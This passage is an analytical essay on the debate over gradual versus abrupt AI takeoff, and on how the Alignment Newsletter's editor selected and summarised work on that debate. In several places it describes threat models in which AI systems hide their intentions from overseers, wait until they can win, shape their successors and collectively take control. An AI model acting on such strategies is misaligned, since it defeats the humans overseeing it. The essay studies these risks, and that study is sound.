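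Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one starting three seconds ahead of the other. If both projects rely entirely on their own research, the distance between the cars grows but the lead stays at three seconds. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both cars equally, the distance grows slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

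The correction weakened the argument considerably. Kokotajlo thought it now pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, at least if many projects share the progress, and he recommended leaving his original post out of LessWrong's annual review of its best writing. Another user disagreed because the claim in the title, that a gradual takeoff can produce a winner, still held. Kokotajlo accepted that, and still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage.

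This episode moved the written debate towards the gradualists because an author who had argued against their comforting conclusion checked his reasoning and withdrew part of it, not because of who could post or vote. He did not become an optimist, however. By then the disaster he found most plausible was a version of Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems. He described it as a coup in which powerful AI systems form a coalition and overthrow the old order. That was more drastic than some readers had understood. One thought Christiano's phrase for it, "correlated automation failure", could equally mean transport and electricity malfunctioning.

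### Could people fix faults as they appeared?

Barnett preferred the term "continuous" to "slow" for a takeoff that follows past trends, with no project jumping far ahead of all earlier ones. His example was neural networks that generate faces. They went from poor black-and-white images in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018, but each paper improved only modestly on the last.

A commenter thought the example was misleading, because few people had tried to generate faces before 2014 and thousands of papers a year soon followed. Researchers may have been making easy improvements that nobody had looked for before, whereas general intelligence has been a target for much longer. Barnett replied that he was only showing that progress could be both continuous and quick, not modeling how AGI would develop.

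His most important claim was that if each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, its operators will have AI systems of nearly equal ability to monitor it. A system that turns on them will not be stronger than everyone else combined, so they can shut it down and learn from what happened. He thought such a failure would look less like a takeover of the world and more like the release of Windows Vista. He concluded that if takeoff is continuous, researchers should concentrate on problems that they cannot solve as they come up.

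Other commenters accepted his smooth curve but denied that it would make this strategy safe. They argued that an AI has no reason to rebel while it cannot win, so it can do useful work, quietly influence the design of its successors, and wait. Each company gains a lot by deploying another mostly obedient system and adds only a little to the danger. Eventually the untrustworthy systems together become stronger than the people using them, and quickly take control, even though no system was much better than the one before.

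Barnett answered that failed rebellions would come before a successful one, and that people would learn from them. If a system could hide its intentions indefinitely, he would count that as a successful rebellion. This is a large concession, because a smooth rise in ability doesn't guarantee that weak systems will reveal their intentions. That depends on how they reason and how well people can inspect them.

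A warning is also useful only if people know how to respond to it. One commenter, who shared much of Nate Soares's outlook, imagined a careful project that leads by several years but whose AI keeps failing its safety tests. The developers don't know how to fix the problem, so they may lose their lead, ignore some of the tests, or keep patching the system until it finds a loophole. Another commenter asked Barnett for an example of an alignment failure that would be easy to solve once someone could reproduce it, and feared that developers would go on patching a bad reward function forever.

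### Do smooth improvements have smooth effects?

Yudkowsky and Christiano, who held the two main positions, debated each other in September 2021. They argued about chimpanzees, economic growth, and whether a small improvement in an AI's design must have a correspondingly small effect on the world.

Christiano applied his argument about slightly worse versions to self-improvement. If the final system could "foom" (improve itself explosively) in a day, then a system years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have gone first. By the same reasoning, there should be a still earlier system that needed longer, so self-improvement should begin at close to the pace of ordinary research. He guessed that when AI systems first match human output in a field, they will take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful.

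Yudkowsky replied that a feedback process can have a threshold. His example was a nuclear pile, in which each fission causes, on average, some number of further fissions. After 10,000 rounds, a chain reaction shrinks to about one 22,000th of its size if that number is 0.999, and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. The two numbers differ by only 0.2%, and an engineer could move a pile from one to the other in an afternoon. Yudkowsky conceded that an almost critical pile had existed before the first critical one, but only about an hour before.

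The arithmetic also gives Christiano some support. In a nuclear pile below the threshold, with a steady supply of neutrons, the neutron level settles at a value that rises as the multiplication factor approaches 1. It is ten times the supply at 0.9, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. Anyone who raised the factor in small steps and stopped to measure the level would see the threshold coming, but people do that only if they already suspect a threshold.

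Yudkowsky also saw thresholds in incentives. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would expect to get caught and so do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide all of it would misbehave. The two systems may be close in ability, on a smooth curve, yet behave completely differently. This is a serious problem for Barnett's strategy, which relies on weaker systems misbehaving first.

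Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement about investment was the easiest to test against evidence. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be an odd prototype in an area that others had barely funded. For example, the Wright brothers' aircraft was a tiny part of all spending on transport, and when DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, no other team of that size was building a similar system. Christiano thought AlphaGo's jump was normal for a field moving from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He expected AI to be attracting trillions of dollars in investment by the time the decisive system arrived, leaving few areas so underfunded. His view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also considered a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to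 speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet and failed. Christiano expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He did not expect many jumps in revenue before the end of the world, partly because of regulation. He would have seen world economic growth of 10% a year, clearly caused by AI, as a sign that Christiano's forecast was starting to come true. But hardly anything short of catastrophe would have distinctively supported his own forecast, and Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win a bet that paid out at the end of the world.

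Christiano's complaint about this was fair. Yudkowsky had said that events repeatedly surprised gradualists, and someone who says that should be able to say beforehand which events would count. Yudkowsky could still be right, since a true theory can predict little until late. Several years of fairly smooth progress could therefore persuade many researchers to become gradualists without being strong evidence against him.

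### Four claims under one word

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought in 2022 that intuitions about continuity lay behind many disagreements in AI safety, including many that weren't about takeoff. He contrasted a true step, in which a quantity jumps from one value to another, with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. A steep slope still has intermediate systems, so developers who constantly test a model for deception during training should first catch it deceiving them clumsily. That would give them more than one attempt at the problem.

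Suppose that the ability of the best AI doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. (Christiano had described to Yudkowsky AI research speeding up in much this way.) The first five doublings take a little over 23 months and multiply ability by 32. The next five multiply it by 32 again and take about 22 days. The curve is continuous, and it can be used to test each of the four claims people made when they called a takeoff slow or continuous.

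Barnett's definition was that there is no break in the trend. The curve satisfies this if forecasters have noticed that the doubling times are getting shorter. A forecaster who expected ability to keep doubling once a year would see five years of expected progress arrive in about three weeks. People who agree on all the data can therefore still disagree about whether the trend broke.

All ten doublings happen within two years, and five of them in the last month, so this takeoff isn't "slow" in the ordinary sense of taking a long time.

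A smooth growth curve does not determine whether a single project wins, because the outcome depends on how much the projects share. If two projects follow the same curve 22 days apart and keep their discoveries secret, the leader is about 4% more capable at the beginning. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, the follower is just finishing its fifth, and the leader is 32 times more capable, although neither project ever jumped. If most discoveries were public, the follower would probably catch up in time, as Kokotajlo realised.

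The world gets nearly two years of increasingly impressive AI as a warning before disaster, far more than Yudkowsky expected. But if training a new model takes three weeks, developers could go from one finished system to another 32 times as capable. The systems in between would exist only as half-trained versions of the new one, and somebody would have to test those versions, recognise the danger and stop the training. Kulveit's tests during training might work in that case, but waiting for faults to appear in finished products would not.

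Progress may also look smoother when plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of the date. Kulveit noted that this makes the jump by AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero much less pronounced. Such a plot helps scientists trying to understand how AI improves, but governments have to respond in calendar time. One reader objected that every sequence of AI systems is a series of separate steps, so the useful question is how large the steps are.

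Kulveit thought AI could still be dangerous if progress was continuous. He could imagine developers aligning individual human-level systems almost perfectly and people still ending up powerless, with no idea what was happening in the world. The first claim can therefore be true even if the other three are false. Many of the people Kokotajlo had heard in 2019 inferred that there would be no winner because there would be no jumps, but that inference needs its own argument.

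### The dispute since 2025

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) revived the case for a sudden takeoff on the forum in a new form. He argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, and expected somebody to discover a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one the human brain uses. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, and he thought it must be fairly simple because its design fits into the genome. Once a system of the new kind did anything impressive, he expected it to far surpass people after at most two calendar years and about 30 person-years of further research. He thought training it might take only one gaming graphics card.

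This version of the argument does not rely on an AI redesigning itself, which had been central to Yudkowsky's early case. Byrnes thought that an AI good enough at AI research to do that would already be dangerously capable at everything else. He also challenged gradualists to name the bottleneck that would make progress from the first impressive system to superintelligence take many years. Something would have to be slow to improve throughout that time, and he couldn't see what.

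In one long reply, a commenter argued that the first versions of a brain-like algorithm would probably use computing power very inefficiently, perhaps a thousand times less efficiently than a brain. They would therefore appear on huge computer clusters, and people would combine them with LLMs to get useful work out of them early. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, he expected a much larger machine to be automating big parts of AI research. He also pointed out that chess and Go programs had taken years to pass through the human range. From AlphaGo Zero's results, he estimated that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best humans takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Inefficiency is plausible for early versions of most technologies, but his argument leaves open how long it would last.

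Byrnes guessed that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance saw LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. When he opened the Alignment Forum at random, he scrolled through 20 posts before finding one that was neither about the alignment of current LLMs nor based on their scaling up continuously. Both figures are rough indications of how far opinion had shifted, and they come from somebody who felt outnumbered. They also don't separate belief in present methods from belief in smooth progress.

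According to a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes had written that Christiano counted Yudkowsky's expectation that a small group would win as a failed prediction. The commenter quoted the passage and argued that the only prediction Christiano had called incorrect was about the Higgs boson. The post now says that Christiano used the expectation about a small group as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement.

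Participants in the discussion again disagreed about how to use the word "continuous". One was willing to apply it to a change from LLMs to a system like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without being given the rules. Another found this baffling because the two kinds of system seemed to him wildly different from the standpoint of alignment. The first replied that progress can be continuous in speed while the systems differ in other important ways. A third, who agreed with both, suggested that they stop using the word.

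In 2026 the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen made a similar case against using the terms "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" at all. He considered Christiano's four-year test arbitrary and saw no reason to treat the futures that pass it as a natural group. He also thought the terms let people assume other things without saying so, for instance that a slow takeoff means the public will take notice or that alignment will be much easier. He preferred that people estimate the time between specific milestones, such as the automation of programming, of all AI research and of nearly the whole economy.

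One person replied that "fast" and "slow" were bad names for a real distinction, which had been among the main cruxes in AI safety for about ten years. They argued that replacing it with dates would lead people to compare forecasts instead of examining the reasons behind them. Larsen's milestones would expose many of the confusions in the steep curve above, but two people could give the same dates and still disagree about whether safety tests on one system provide any evidence about the next.

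Measurements of recent AI progress can settle only part of this. A steady trend among LLMs is evidence against frequent jumps along the way, but Christiano had already found that Yudkowsky expected few. The trend is even weaker evidence about a new kind of AI that no existing trend covers. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argued that people overstate the long record of improvements in LLM algorithms, and that the real improvements came largely from the way LLMs depend on data and computing power. If he is right about that dependence, a smooth record for LLMs is poor evidence about their successors, though it is much better evidence for Christiano's side if the new algorithm Byrnes expects never arrives.

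Readers also upvoted posts that argued against the reassuring version of the gradual view. Kokotajlo's original post had 122 points on LessWrong, according to a list of links under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The second part of Byrnes's series, which argued that aligning such an AI would be very hard, had 175, according to the links under *Foom & Doom 1*. LessWrong's moderators also chose the first part of the series for special promotion, and the moderator who announced the choice wrote that the post had made them reconsider some of the strategic landscape.

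These scores are a poor measure of what readers thought when the posts came out. They include votes from ordinary LessWrong users, and people can keep voting for years, so Kokotajlo's total may partly reflect his later fame or the annual review. LessWrong's readership also changed between 2019 and 2025. People also vote for reasons other than agreement. One reader gave Kokotajlo's withdrawal a strong upvote because he had identified and corrected a specific mistake.

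## Selection: what the newsletter covered and what it left out

Anyone on the Alignment Forum could find a post arguing for a sudden takeoff, however few votes it got, but readers of the Alignment Newsletter saw only what Shah had picked. An editor can bias a debate without stating an opinion, because readers rarely notice what is missing. Shah explained his choices in unusual detail, and in 2019 and 2021 he described two habits that could have worked against MIRI.

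### How an issue was made

The newsletter began at a CHAI seminar, where somebody suggested that members take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah was already collecting and summarising papers for himself, so he offered to do it alone. He tried it out inside CHAI for a little under two months before the first public issue. By the fourth internal issue he had more links than he could summarise, and he began sending some without a summary.

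Shah found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website that recommends new academic papers. By April 2019 he was seeing more attention-grabbing posts and less research on Twitter, and Arxiv Sanity had basically stopped working for him. Meanwhile the Alignment Forum was adding to the amount he wanted to cover, and this combination may have helped the forum's writers. Academic work can't have been shut out, though, because when Shah surveyed his readers in 2021, they most often said that the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, especially with work that wasn't on the forum.

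Shah could usually decide within about five minutes whether to include something, but reading and summarising it took much longer. In the first year an issue took him about 15 hours, or 15 to 20 hours in total once others were helping. He entered each summary in a spreadsheet, and a script turned the new rows into an email. The email began with highlights, the items he thought most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading. He sorted the rest into categories such as agent foundations, learning human intent, forecasting, and AI strategy and policy.

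The public spreadsheet held everything from the newsletter, plus a few other papers. Shah suggested that people think of him as the person who maintained it and incidentally emailed out a list of changes every week. He recommended searching it before reading a new paper or starting a literature review, and offered "Prosaic AI alignment" as a search to try. He expected the summaries to fall behind as the field grew, but he intended to keep adding links.

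Richard Ngo began writing summaries in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. In the summer of 2019 the newsletter went from weekly to fortnightly. Shah advertised for help, took on six more people and resumed weekly publication. By April 2021 nine people besides him could in theory contribute, but more than half had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote them only occasionally. The EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry from that month describes Shah as the author of most of the content.

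He considered the scheme a success and could have kept it going by occasionally recruiting new people. He let it lapse because he now wanted the newsletter to cover fewer things and focus on his own views. One reader had argued in 2019 that a wider range of contributors was the best protection against everyone in the field absorbing the same opinions, and by 2021 the newsletter had largely lost that protection.

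Even with more staff, the newsletter would have had to choose what to cover. Another reader proposed turning it into a small organisation with a full-time editor. Shah replied that if he worked on it full time, it would roughly double in length, and he was fairly sure that people already didn't read all of it.

### Two admissions

In April 2019 Shah wrote that he often left out good agent foundations work "because it's hard for me to understand". He thought the spreadsheet was pretty good for the parts of AI safety he knew best. When a reader asked for a digest of the most important papers, he suggested starting from another writer's annual literature review and then looking up the summaries. One reason was that the review might include an agent foundations paper he had missed.

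In April 2021 he wrote that he was choosing articles partly by how much they agreed with his own understanding of AI alignment. He warned that other researchers would probably choose quite a different set, and that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field as it had been. He also asked readers not to treat inclusion as a judgement of anyone's work.

Shah said the change came about because his views had settled soon after the newsletter's first anniversary. He still felt good about what he had said in an August 2019 conversation, apparently AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. In that interview he listed the beliefs on which concern about AI safety depends and put gradual takeoff first, because it would let people correct AI systems as they went along. So gradual takeoff was probably part of the understanding he later used to choose articles.

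An editor may leave something out because he can't follow it, because the subject doesn't interest him, or because he thinks it is wrong. Each reason would produce a different pattern of omissions in the newsletter.

If Shah left work out because he couldn't follow it, he would have omitted hard papers whatever they concluded and still covered readable ones from the same group. He would probably have listed some of the hard papers as bare links, since he could recognise that they were good without being able to explain them.

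If he left out what didn't interest him, whole subjects should be missing, including both sides of any argument within them. For example, he usually skipped a replication unless he had doubted the original result.

If he left out work because he disagreed with it, we would expect him to cover one side's arguments on a subject and omit equally readable arguments from the other side. Only this pattern would be good evidence of bias on takeoff.

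The 2019 admission is about difficulty. That difficulty hurt MIRI's research programme, because newsletter readers saw less of its theorists' work, but it has little to do with takeoff. The arguments about takeoff are mostly in plain English, about chimpanzees, companies and nuclear piles, and Shah had no trouble following them.

The 2021 admission is harder to classify. He introduced it by saying he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, which sounds as if he was selecting by interest. But under the editorial policy he set out in issue 149, in May 2021, disagreement could also have affected his choices. He wanted an article to contain a new idea, with enough evidence to convince him that it was true, useful or worth considering. An argument he rejected could still qualify as "worth considering". But most people need less convincing when they already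 agree, so an editor can apply a rule like this in good faith and still favour his own side.

In 2019 he had a policy that worked against this. He worried that researchers might all adopt a belief because it had been in the newsletter, so he tried to give space to views he disagreed with and to summarise them as well as he could. He didn't repeat that commitment in the 2021 policy, but he still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post directly about alignment.

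According to the policy, Shah also usually left claims he thought were wrong out of his summaries, unless they were central to the article. He often showed authors the text beforehand, and they were usually happy with it apart from small corrections, but an author may not object to losing a minor point if the main one is kept. A reader who relied on the summary would think the article was somewhat closer to Shah's views than it was.

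### A year's research in one post

Shah made the same kind of choices on a larger scale in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which he featured in issue 84 on 29 January 2020. He linked to more than 300 of roughly 500 candidate articles. The long version is about 8,300 words, so many articles got a sentence or less. He left the names of authors and organisations out of the text so that readers could judge the ideas without relying on trust in whoever proposed them. This was useful because Kokotajlo had found that people often supported gradual takeoff by citing Christiano.

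He acknowledged that he had barely covered interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) or assured autonomy, because he hadn't been following them. Machine-learning researchers do most of the work in these fields, so his lack of expertise reduced coverage of their work as well as MIRI's. He also said he had left out or only briefly linked papers whose main result was a better score on some metric, since he could say little else about them in a yearly review.

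Shah's treatment of MIRI's subjects fits well with a lack of expertise. He explained MIRI's work on embedded agency and described two hypotheses that had come out of it. For decision theory, he gave a sentence or two on why people study it and a list of links labelled by the theory each post attacked or defended, without explaining the arguments. He said he didn't follow decision theory closely. Both are agent foundations topics, so a bias against MIRI would presumably have hurt the coverage of both.

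Takeoff is a better test, because he understood both sides. He reported that two posts had argued for continuous takeoff and that there had been no compelling response, adding that this did not mean researchers agreed. He then went through three reasons somebody might expect a jump:

- There may be one correct architecture for intelligence, and ability would leap when someone found it. He pointed out that birds and primates had evolved different brain designs that both work well.
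- AI systems might merge their goals and so cooperate far better than people in a company can.
- Humans came to dominate other species quickly once they could learn from each other's culture, and AI might do the same. He replied that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 could already count as learning from culture, so this might be evidence against a jump.

Shah included arguments for an abrupt takeoff, but guessed that they were not the ones MIRI researchers, the best-known supporters of that view, would make. His selection does not seem biased, because MIRI still had not published a full reply that he could have used instead. He also thanked Bensinger, of MIRI, among others for their help, so at least one person on that side presumably had a chance to object.

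The review reached people beyond the newsletter's readers. LessWrong's moderators gave it special promotion, and one of them called work of this kind crucial for keeping a common record of progress. Shah also based his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment* largely on the review, and told his audience that he was surveying a broad range of work and not his personal interests. That was fair for the subjects he followed, but the talk probably also left out anything he had missed while writing the review.

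### Fewer and longer summaries

Shah distinguished between summaries that advertise a paper and summaries that explain it. An advertisement gives the problem and the result so readers can decide whether to open the paper. An explanation also gives the main insights, definitions of jargon and examples, so readers can learn from the paper without opening it. He started with advertisements and moved towards explanations. By 2021 he was covering fewer articles per issue than two years earlier, though much more alignment research was coming out. He devoted some issues to a single topic.

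This made each choice matter more. Suppose 24 equally good articles come out in a week, 12 on each side of a dispute, and an editor always picks the side he agrees with first. If he has room for 20 short advertisements, he must take 8 from the other side to fill the issue. If he has room for only 6 long explanations, he can fill it entirely from his own side. Nothing suggests that Shah chose so crudely, but a slight preference that would hardly have mattered in 2018 could have had a visible effect by 2021.

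A long explanation can also replace the original article. Shah suggested this as one reason a smaller share of readers were clicking through. Readers who stop at the summary depend on the editor both to choose the articles and to explain what they claim.

In the 2021 survey, which got 66 responses, readers rated each part of the newsletter from 1 to 5. Regular summaries averaged 4.27. Issues devoted to one topic, which had the longest summaries, averaged 3.88, the lowest of any part, although some other parts scored almost the same. Shah concluded that he should probably do fewer of these issues. He would still do one on something like biological anchors, a method of forecasting when AI will transform the world by comparing the computing power it needs with estimates for the brain and evolution. He thought he might write something shorter on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of agents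 that Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, and that would give theorists less space.

### What the newsletter carried on takeoff

Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter*, lists 173 numbered issues with their titles. From issue 54 onwards the titles name a topic, which gives 120 that anyone can sort by subject. Only three are directly about discontinuities or economic growth:

- Issue 97 asks whether history contains large, robust discontinuities, which AI Impacts had been studying since before the newsletter began.
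- Issue 105 is about the economic trajectory of humanity.
- Issue 154 is about what growth theory implies for transformative AI.

Several other issues are on related subjects, such as biological anchors (issue 121) and whether this is the most important century (issue 166). Issues 80 and 171 led with wider disputes about AI risk that included takeoff. Well over half of the 120 titles are about machine learning or the safety of systems trained with it.

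The table gives individual entries on takeoff, or on subjects close to it, with the positions and opinions that went with them.

| Issue | Date | Work | Its position | Opinion attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | January 2020 | Shah's review of 2018–19 | Two posts favour continuous takeoff, and nobody has given a compelling reply | Shah: researchers still disagree |
| 105 | June 2020 | David Roodman on world output since 10,000 BCE | Growth has sped up over history, and the trend points to an explosion by about 2047 | Nicholas, a contributor: unsure what to conclude. Shah: explosive growth is plausible |
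| 105 | June 2020 | Asya Bergal on reasons to doubt that human-level AI is near | Sets out three kinds of evidence without a verdict | Shah: a chance below 5% within 20 years is not very plausible |
| 105 | June 2020 | Kokotajlo's list of 47 things that could happen before AGI | Many of them could matter for safety or policy | Shah: useful for not getting locked into one's own forecast |
| 149 | May 2021 | Andrew Jones on AI systems that play the board game Hex | Skill rises predictably with computing power | None |

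This list is far from complete. Issue 149 had six entries and issue 105 had at least nine, so the newsletter probably had more than a thousand in total, but an issue's title names at most one or two of its entries. The first 53 issues, which cover the year after Christiano and AI Impacts published their cases for gradual takeoff, have no topics in their titles. None of the five entries argues for an abrupt takeoff, but five entries, three of them from a single issue, are too few to show much about the newsletter as a whole.

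Roodman's model looks like a counterexample to the idea that the newsletter favoured gradualism. He found that the doubling time of world output has tended to shrink over history, so a power law fits the record much better than steady exponential growth. The fitted curve reaches infinite output around 2047. He also built a version with random variation to test how surprising each period was, given the data before it. Growth during and after the Industrial Revolution was above the model's 90th percentile, and growth over the past 30 years was near its 25th. A good model should not err in the same direction for several periods in a row.

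Nicholas, who wrote the summary, said in his opinion that he was still confused about what to conclude, since an ordinary exponential fits the past 70 years quite well. Shah added a separate signed opinion, in which he took away that explosive growth of the kind people discuss in AI risk was plausible, "despite how crazy it initially sounds", though growth would eventually reach some limit. A reader then asked why AGI should continue a curve that ordinary technology had produced since the founding of Jericho, unless both had the same cause.

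However, explosive growth does not have to be abrupt. Suppose output is inversely proportional to the time left before some final date. It then doubles between eight and four years before that date, again between four and two years before, and again between two years and one year before. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling starts, so this curve meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. In the 2018–19 review, Shah had already written that extending the historical growth trend would probably be compatible with that definition. The entry therefore shows that he took very fast change seriously, but it isn't evidence that he gave space to the case for a sudden jump.

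The Hex entry could have made readers more confident in gradual progress without mentioning the takeoff debate. Jones trained systems on boards of different sizes and found that he could predict results on large boards fairly accurately from results on small ones. With each step up in board size, the computing power needed grew 4-fold for better-than-random play and 7-fold for perfect play. The ratio between the two therefore grew by a factor of 1.75 with each step, so larger boards required a greater increase in computing power to get from the first signs of skill to perfect play. One board game is weak evidence about general intelligence. But the newsletter carried a lot of machine-learning research, and frequent reports of smooth trends like this one might have influenced readers more than the occasional post on takeoff.

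The newsletter did cover MIRI's work. Near the end of 2020, Shah devoted all of issue 127 to Cartesian frames, a theory by MIRI's Scott Garrabrant about ways of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. A simple frame is a table. For example, the rows might be a person's options, taking an umbrella or leaving it at home, and the columns might be rain and sunshine. Each of the four cells is then a way the world could turn out. The theory compares different tables for the same world, including ones that divide agent from environment differently.

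This is the kind of difficult, abstract work that Shah had said he often left out, yet he gave it more room than almost anything else that year. Readers apparently appreciated the issue, which has 53 points on LessWrong, the fifth-highest score of all 173. He returned to Garrabrant's work in issue 163, which covered finite factored sets, a mathematical way to infer cause and time order from data. Issue 105 also had an agent foundations category, and one of the issue's highlights was Alex Flint's definition of optimization, which drew on MIRI's embedded agency work. Shah thought the definition was significantly better than any earlier attempt.

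These issues are good evidence against the idea that Shah excluded MIRI's research because he disagreed with MIRI. They aren't evidence either way about abrupt takeoff, since someone can find Cartesian frames fascinating and still expect AI to improve in small steps. MIRI's side had published few written arguments about takeoff, which explains the 2020 coverage at least as well as bias does. That explanation is weaker from late 2021, when Yudkowsky began publishing long discussions of his views.

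### The end of the run

After issue 171 the newsletter stopped for months. It came back in July 2022 with issue 172, which Shah titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", and then issue 173, on recent language-model results from DeepMind, where he now worked. Issue 173 is the last in both the LessWrong list and Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, where the audio version is dated 21 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2019 Shah had promised himself that if he ever decided to stop, he would write for another three months so that the newsletter didn't end abruptly.

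## Opinion: how the editor's view of takeoff entered the newsletter

Summaries in the Alignment Newsletter usually came with an opinion paragraph, headed "Rohin's opinion" or with another contributor's name. In April 2019 Shah said these opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He thought many papers were written more to impress than to convey facts, and that even honest authors tend to overrate their ideas because people write up what they already think is important. He believed a researcher who hadn't done the work could give readers a better sense of how much it mattered. He worried that nobody was doing this for his own posts and saw no easy solution.

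A signed opinion can sway readers, but they know whose it is. Suppose a post argues that AI will improve abruptly. If the editor summarises the argument properly and then writes that he finds it unconvincing, readers can consider the argument and discount his opinion. They can't correct for a summary that leaves out the best premise, because they don't know that anything is missing.

Even with the label, Shah had the last word in each entry. Objections went into the comments on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and one reader pointed out in 2019 that many email subscribers would never see them. Shah also kept strong criticism of individual papers for other channels, which the same reader thought sensible but which left that reader feeling less need to correct him. In the first year, Shah got a comment on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks. He worried that readers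 might all absorb one belief from him, and his main example was his general opposition to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking about AI safety.

### Four optimists in one issue

Shah's view of takeoff is easiest to see in issue 80, from January 2020. He devoted it to four of AI Impacts' 2019 interviews with researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety, leaving out one with Ernest Davis. The four interviewees were Christiano, Robin Hanson, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave, and Shah himself. Shah described all four as optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default".

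Shah thought they agreed on three main points. First, they were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and found discontinuities relatively unlikely. Second, they expected the problem to become easier to solve once researchers knew more about powerful AI systems. Third, they expected the machine-learning community to try to fix the problem as evidence of it emerged. The last two points depend heavily on the first, because evidence helps only if it arrives while people can still act on it.

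Each also had his own arguments. Christiano started from a prior, a judgement made before looking at the details. If a hundred things each reduced the expected value of the future by 10%, only about one part in 38,000 would be left, so any particular thing is unlikely to be that bad. He then listed several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a chance to escape harm. There might be no real problem, people might cope with it just by trying, they might solve it on paper first, or they might decline to build the dangerous system.

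In the interview with AI Impacts, Christiano put the odds that there is a non-trivial problem at about two to one, and the chance of solving it on paper at one in three or more. If each of these two chances to avoid a bad outcome fails two times in three, and the other two each fail half the time, all four fail about 11% of the time. The 50% figures are invented, and Christiano warned that the failures are correlated, since incompetent people would probably fail at several things at once. But the example shows how a few middling chances can combine to produce a figure near his 10%.

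Hanson expected intelligence to consist of many fairly narrow tools that people would have to find one at a time. He therefore expected AI to improve incrementally, and thought human-level AI was probably centuries away. He thought that about a hundred people should be paying attention to the risk, and that any further effort would be more useful later.

Gleave saw little reason to expect a jump because AI seemed to be advancing through more computing power rather than fundamental insights. He gave about a 10% chance that safety was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's position suggests, in which every design is unsafe unless it rests on mathematical principles. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether Gleave had called discontinuous progress "extremely unlikely", since the transcript sounded less confident. In his summary, Shah had written only that Gleave didn't see much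 reason to expect it.

Shah's most unusual argument was that AI systems would become easier to understand as they improved, because they would start to use human concepts. He guessed that a system ten times as intelligent as a human would probably still think in terms humans could follow. People could then rely on such systems to oversee much stronger ones.

In his signed opinions, Shah often disagreed with the other optimists, and several times he was the more worried one. Hanson believed that when someone delegates work to a smarter agent, the possible losses are limited. Shah found this "crazy" if the agent is perfectly rational. He accepted Christiano's claim that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable fairly soon or provably impossible, but he didn't think AI risk was a clean problem, so he thought it might take longer to solve. (His summary gives ten years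 for "fairly soon", while AI Impacts' own summary gives a hundred. Christiano had mentioned both.)

Shah even expected a sudden jump in the number of tasks at which AI beats people. He thought humans can learn so many tasks because of a few underlying abilities, such as learning from culture, and that almost every task requires these at near-human level. The jump would come once AI reached that level. He considered the number of tasks a bad measure of progress for this reason, but someone following the news at the time might well conclude that takeoff had been abrupt.

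### How much of the optimism rests on takeoff

Shah estimated an around 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without additional effort by longtermists, who put great weight on the long-run future. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called this figure "unusually large" and attributed it largely to Shah's expectation that progress would be gradual and correctable.

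The AI Impacts summary includes two qualifications that issue 80 leaves out. The 90% was Shah's estimate before he took other researchers' opinions into account, and it covered only human extinction caused by AI systems working against people. The newsletter's wording made the estimate sound more settled and broader than it was. The qualifications were not slips of the tongue, because the interviewers were letting people edit the transcripts before publication. They explained this in the LessWrong discussion of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, adding that they hadn't originally planned to publish the conversations.

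Shah put the chance of doom at 70% if takeoff was discontinuous. He was far less sure of this number than of his others, because he was very confused about what such a world would look like. He called takeoff his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers. He also admitted that three of the four paragraphs of his argument were quite weak if takeoff was discontinuous.

In Issue 80, he considered a gradual takeoff much more likely than a discontinuous one, but didn't give a probability for the latter. The two figures he did give set an upper limit on it. If gradual takeoff carried no risk, the whole 10% would have to come from discontinuous takeoff, and its probability would be 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Any risk from gradual takeoff lowers that number. Because he was so unsure of the 70%, the table also shows the results for 50% and 90%.

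| Risk if takeoff is gradual | Chance of discontinuity, if it brings doom 50% of the time | If 70% (Shah's figure) | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| 2% | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| 5% | 11% | 8% | 6% |

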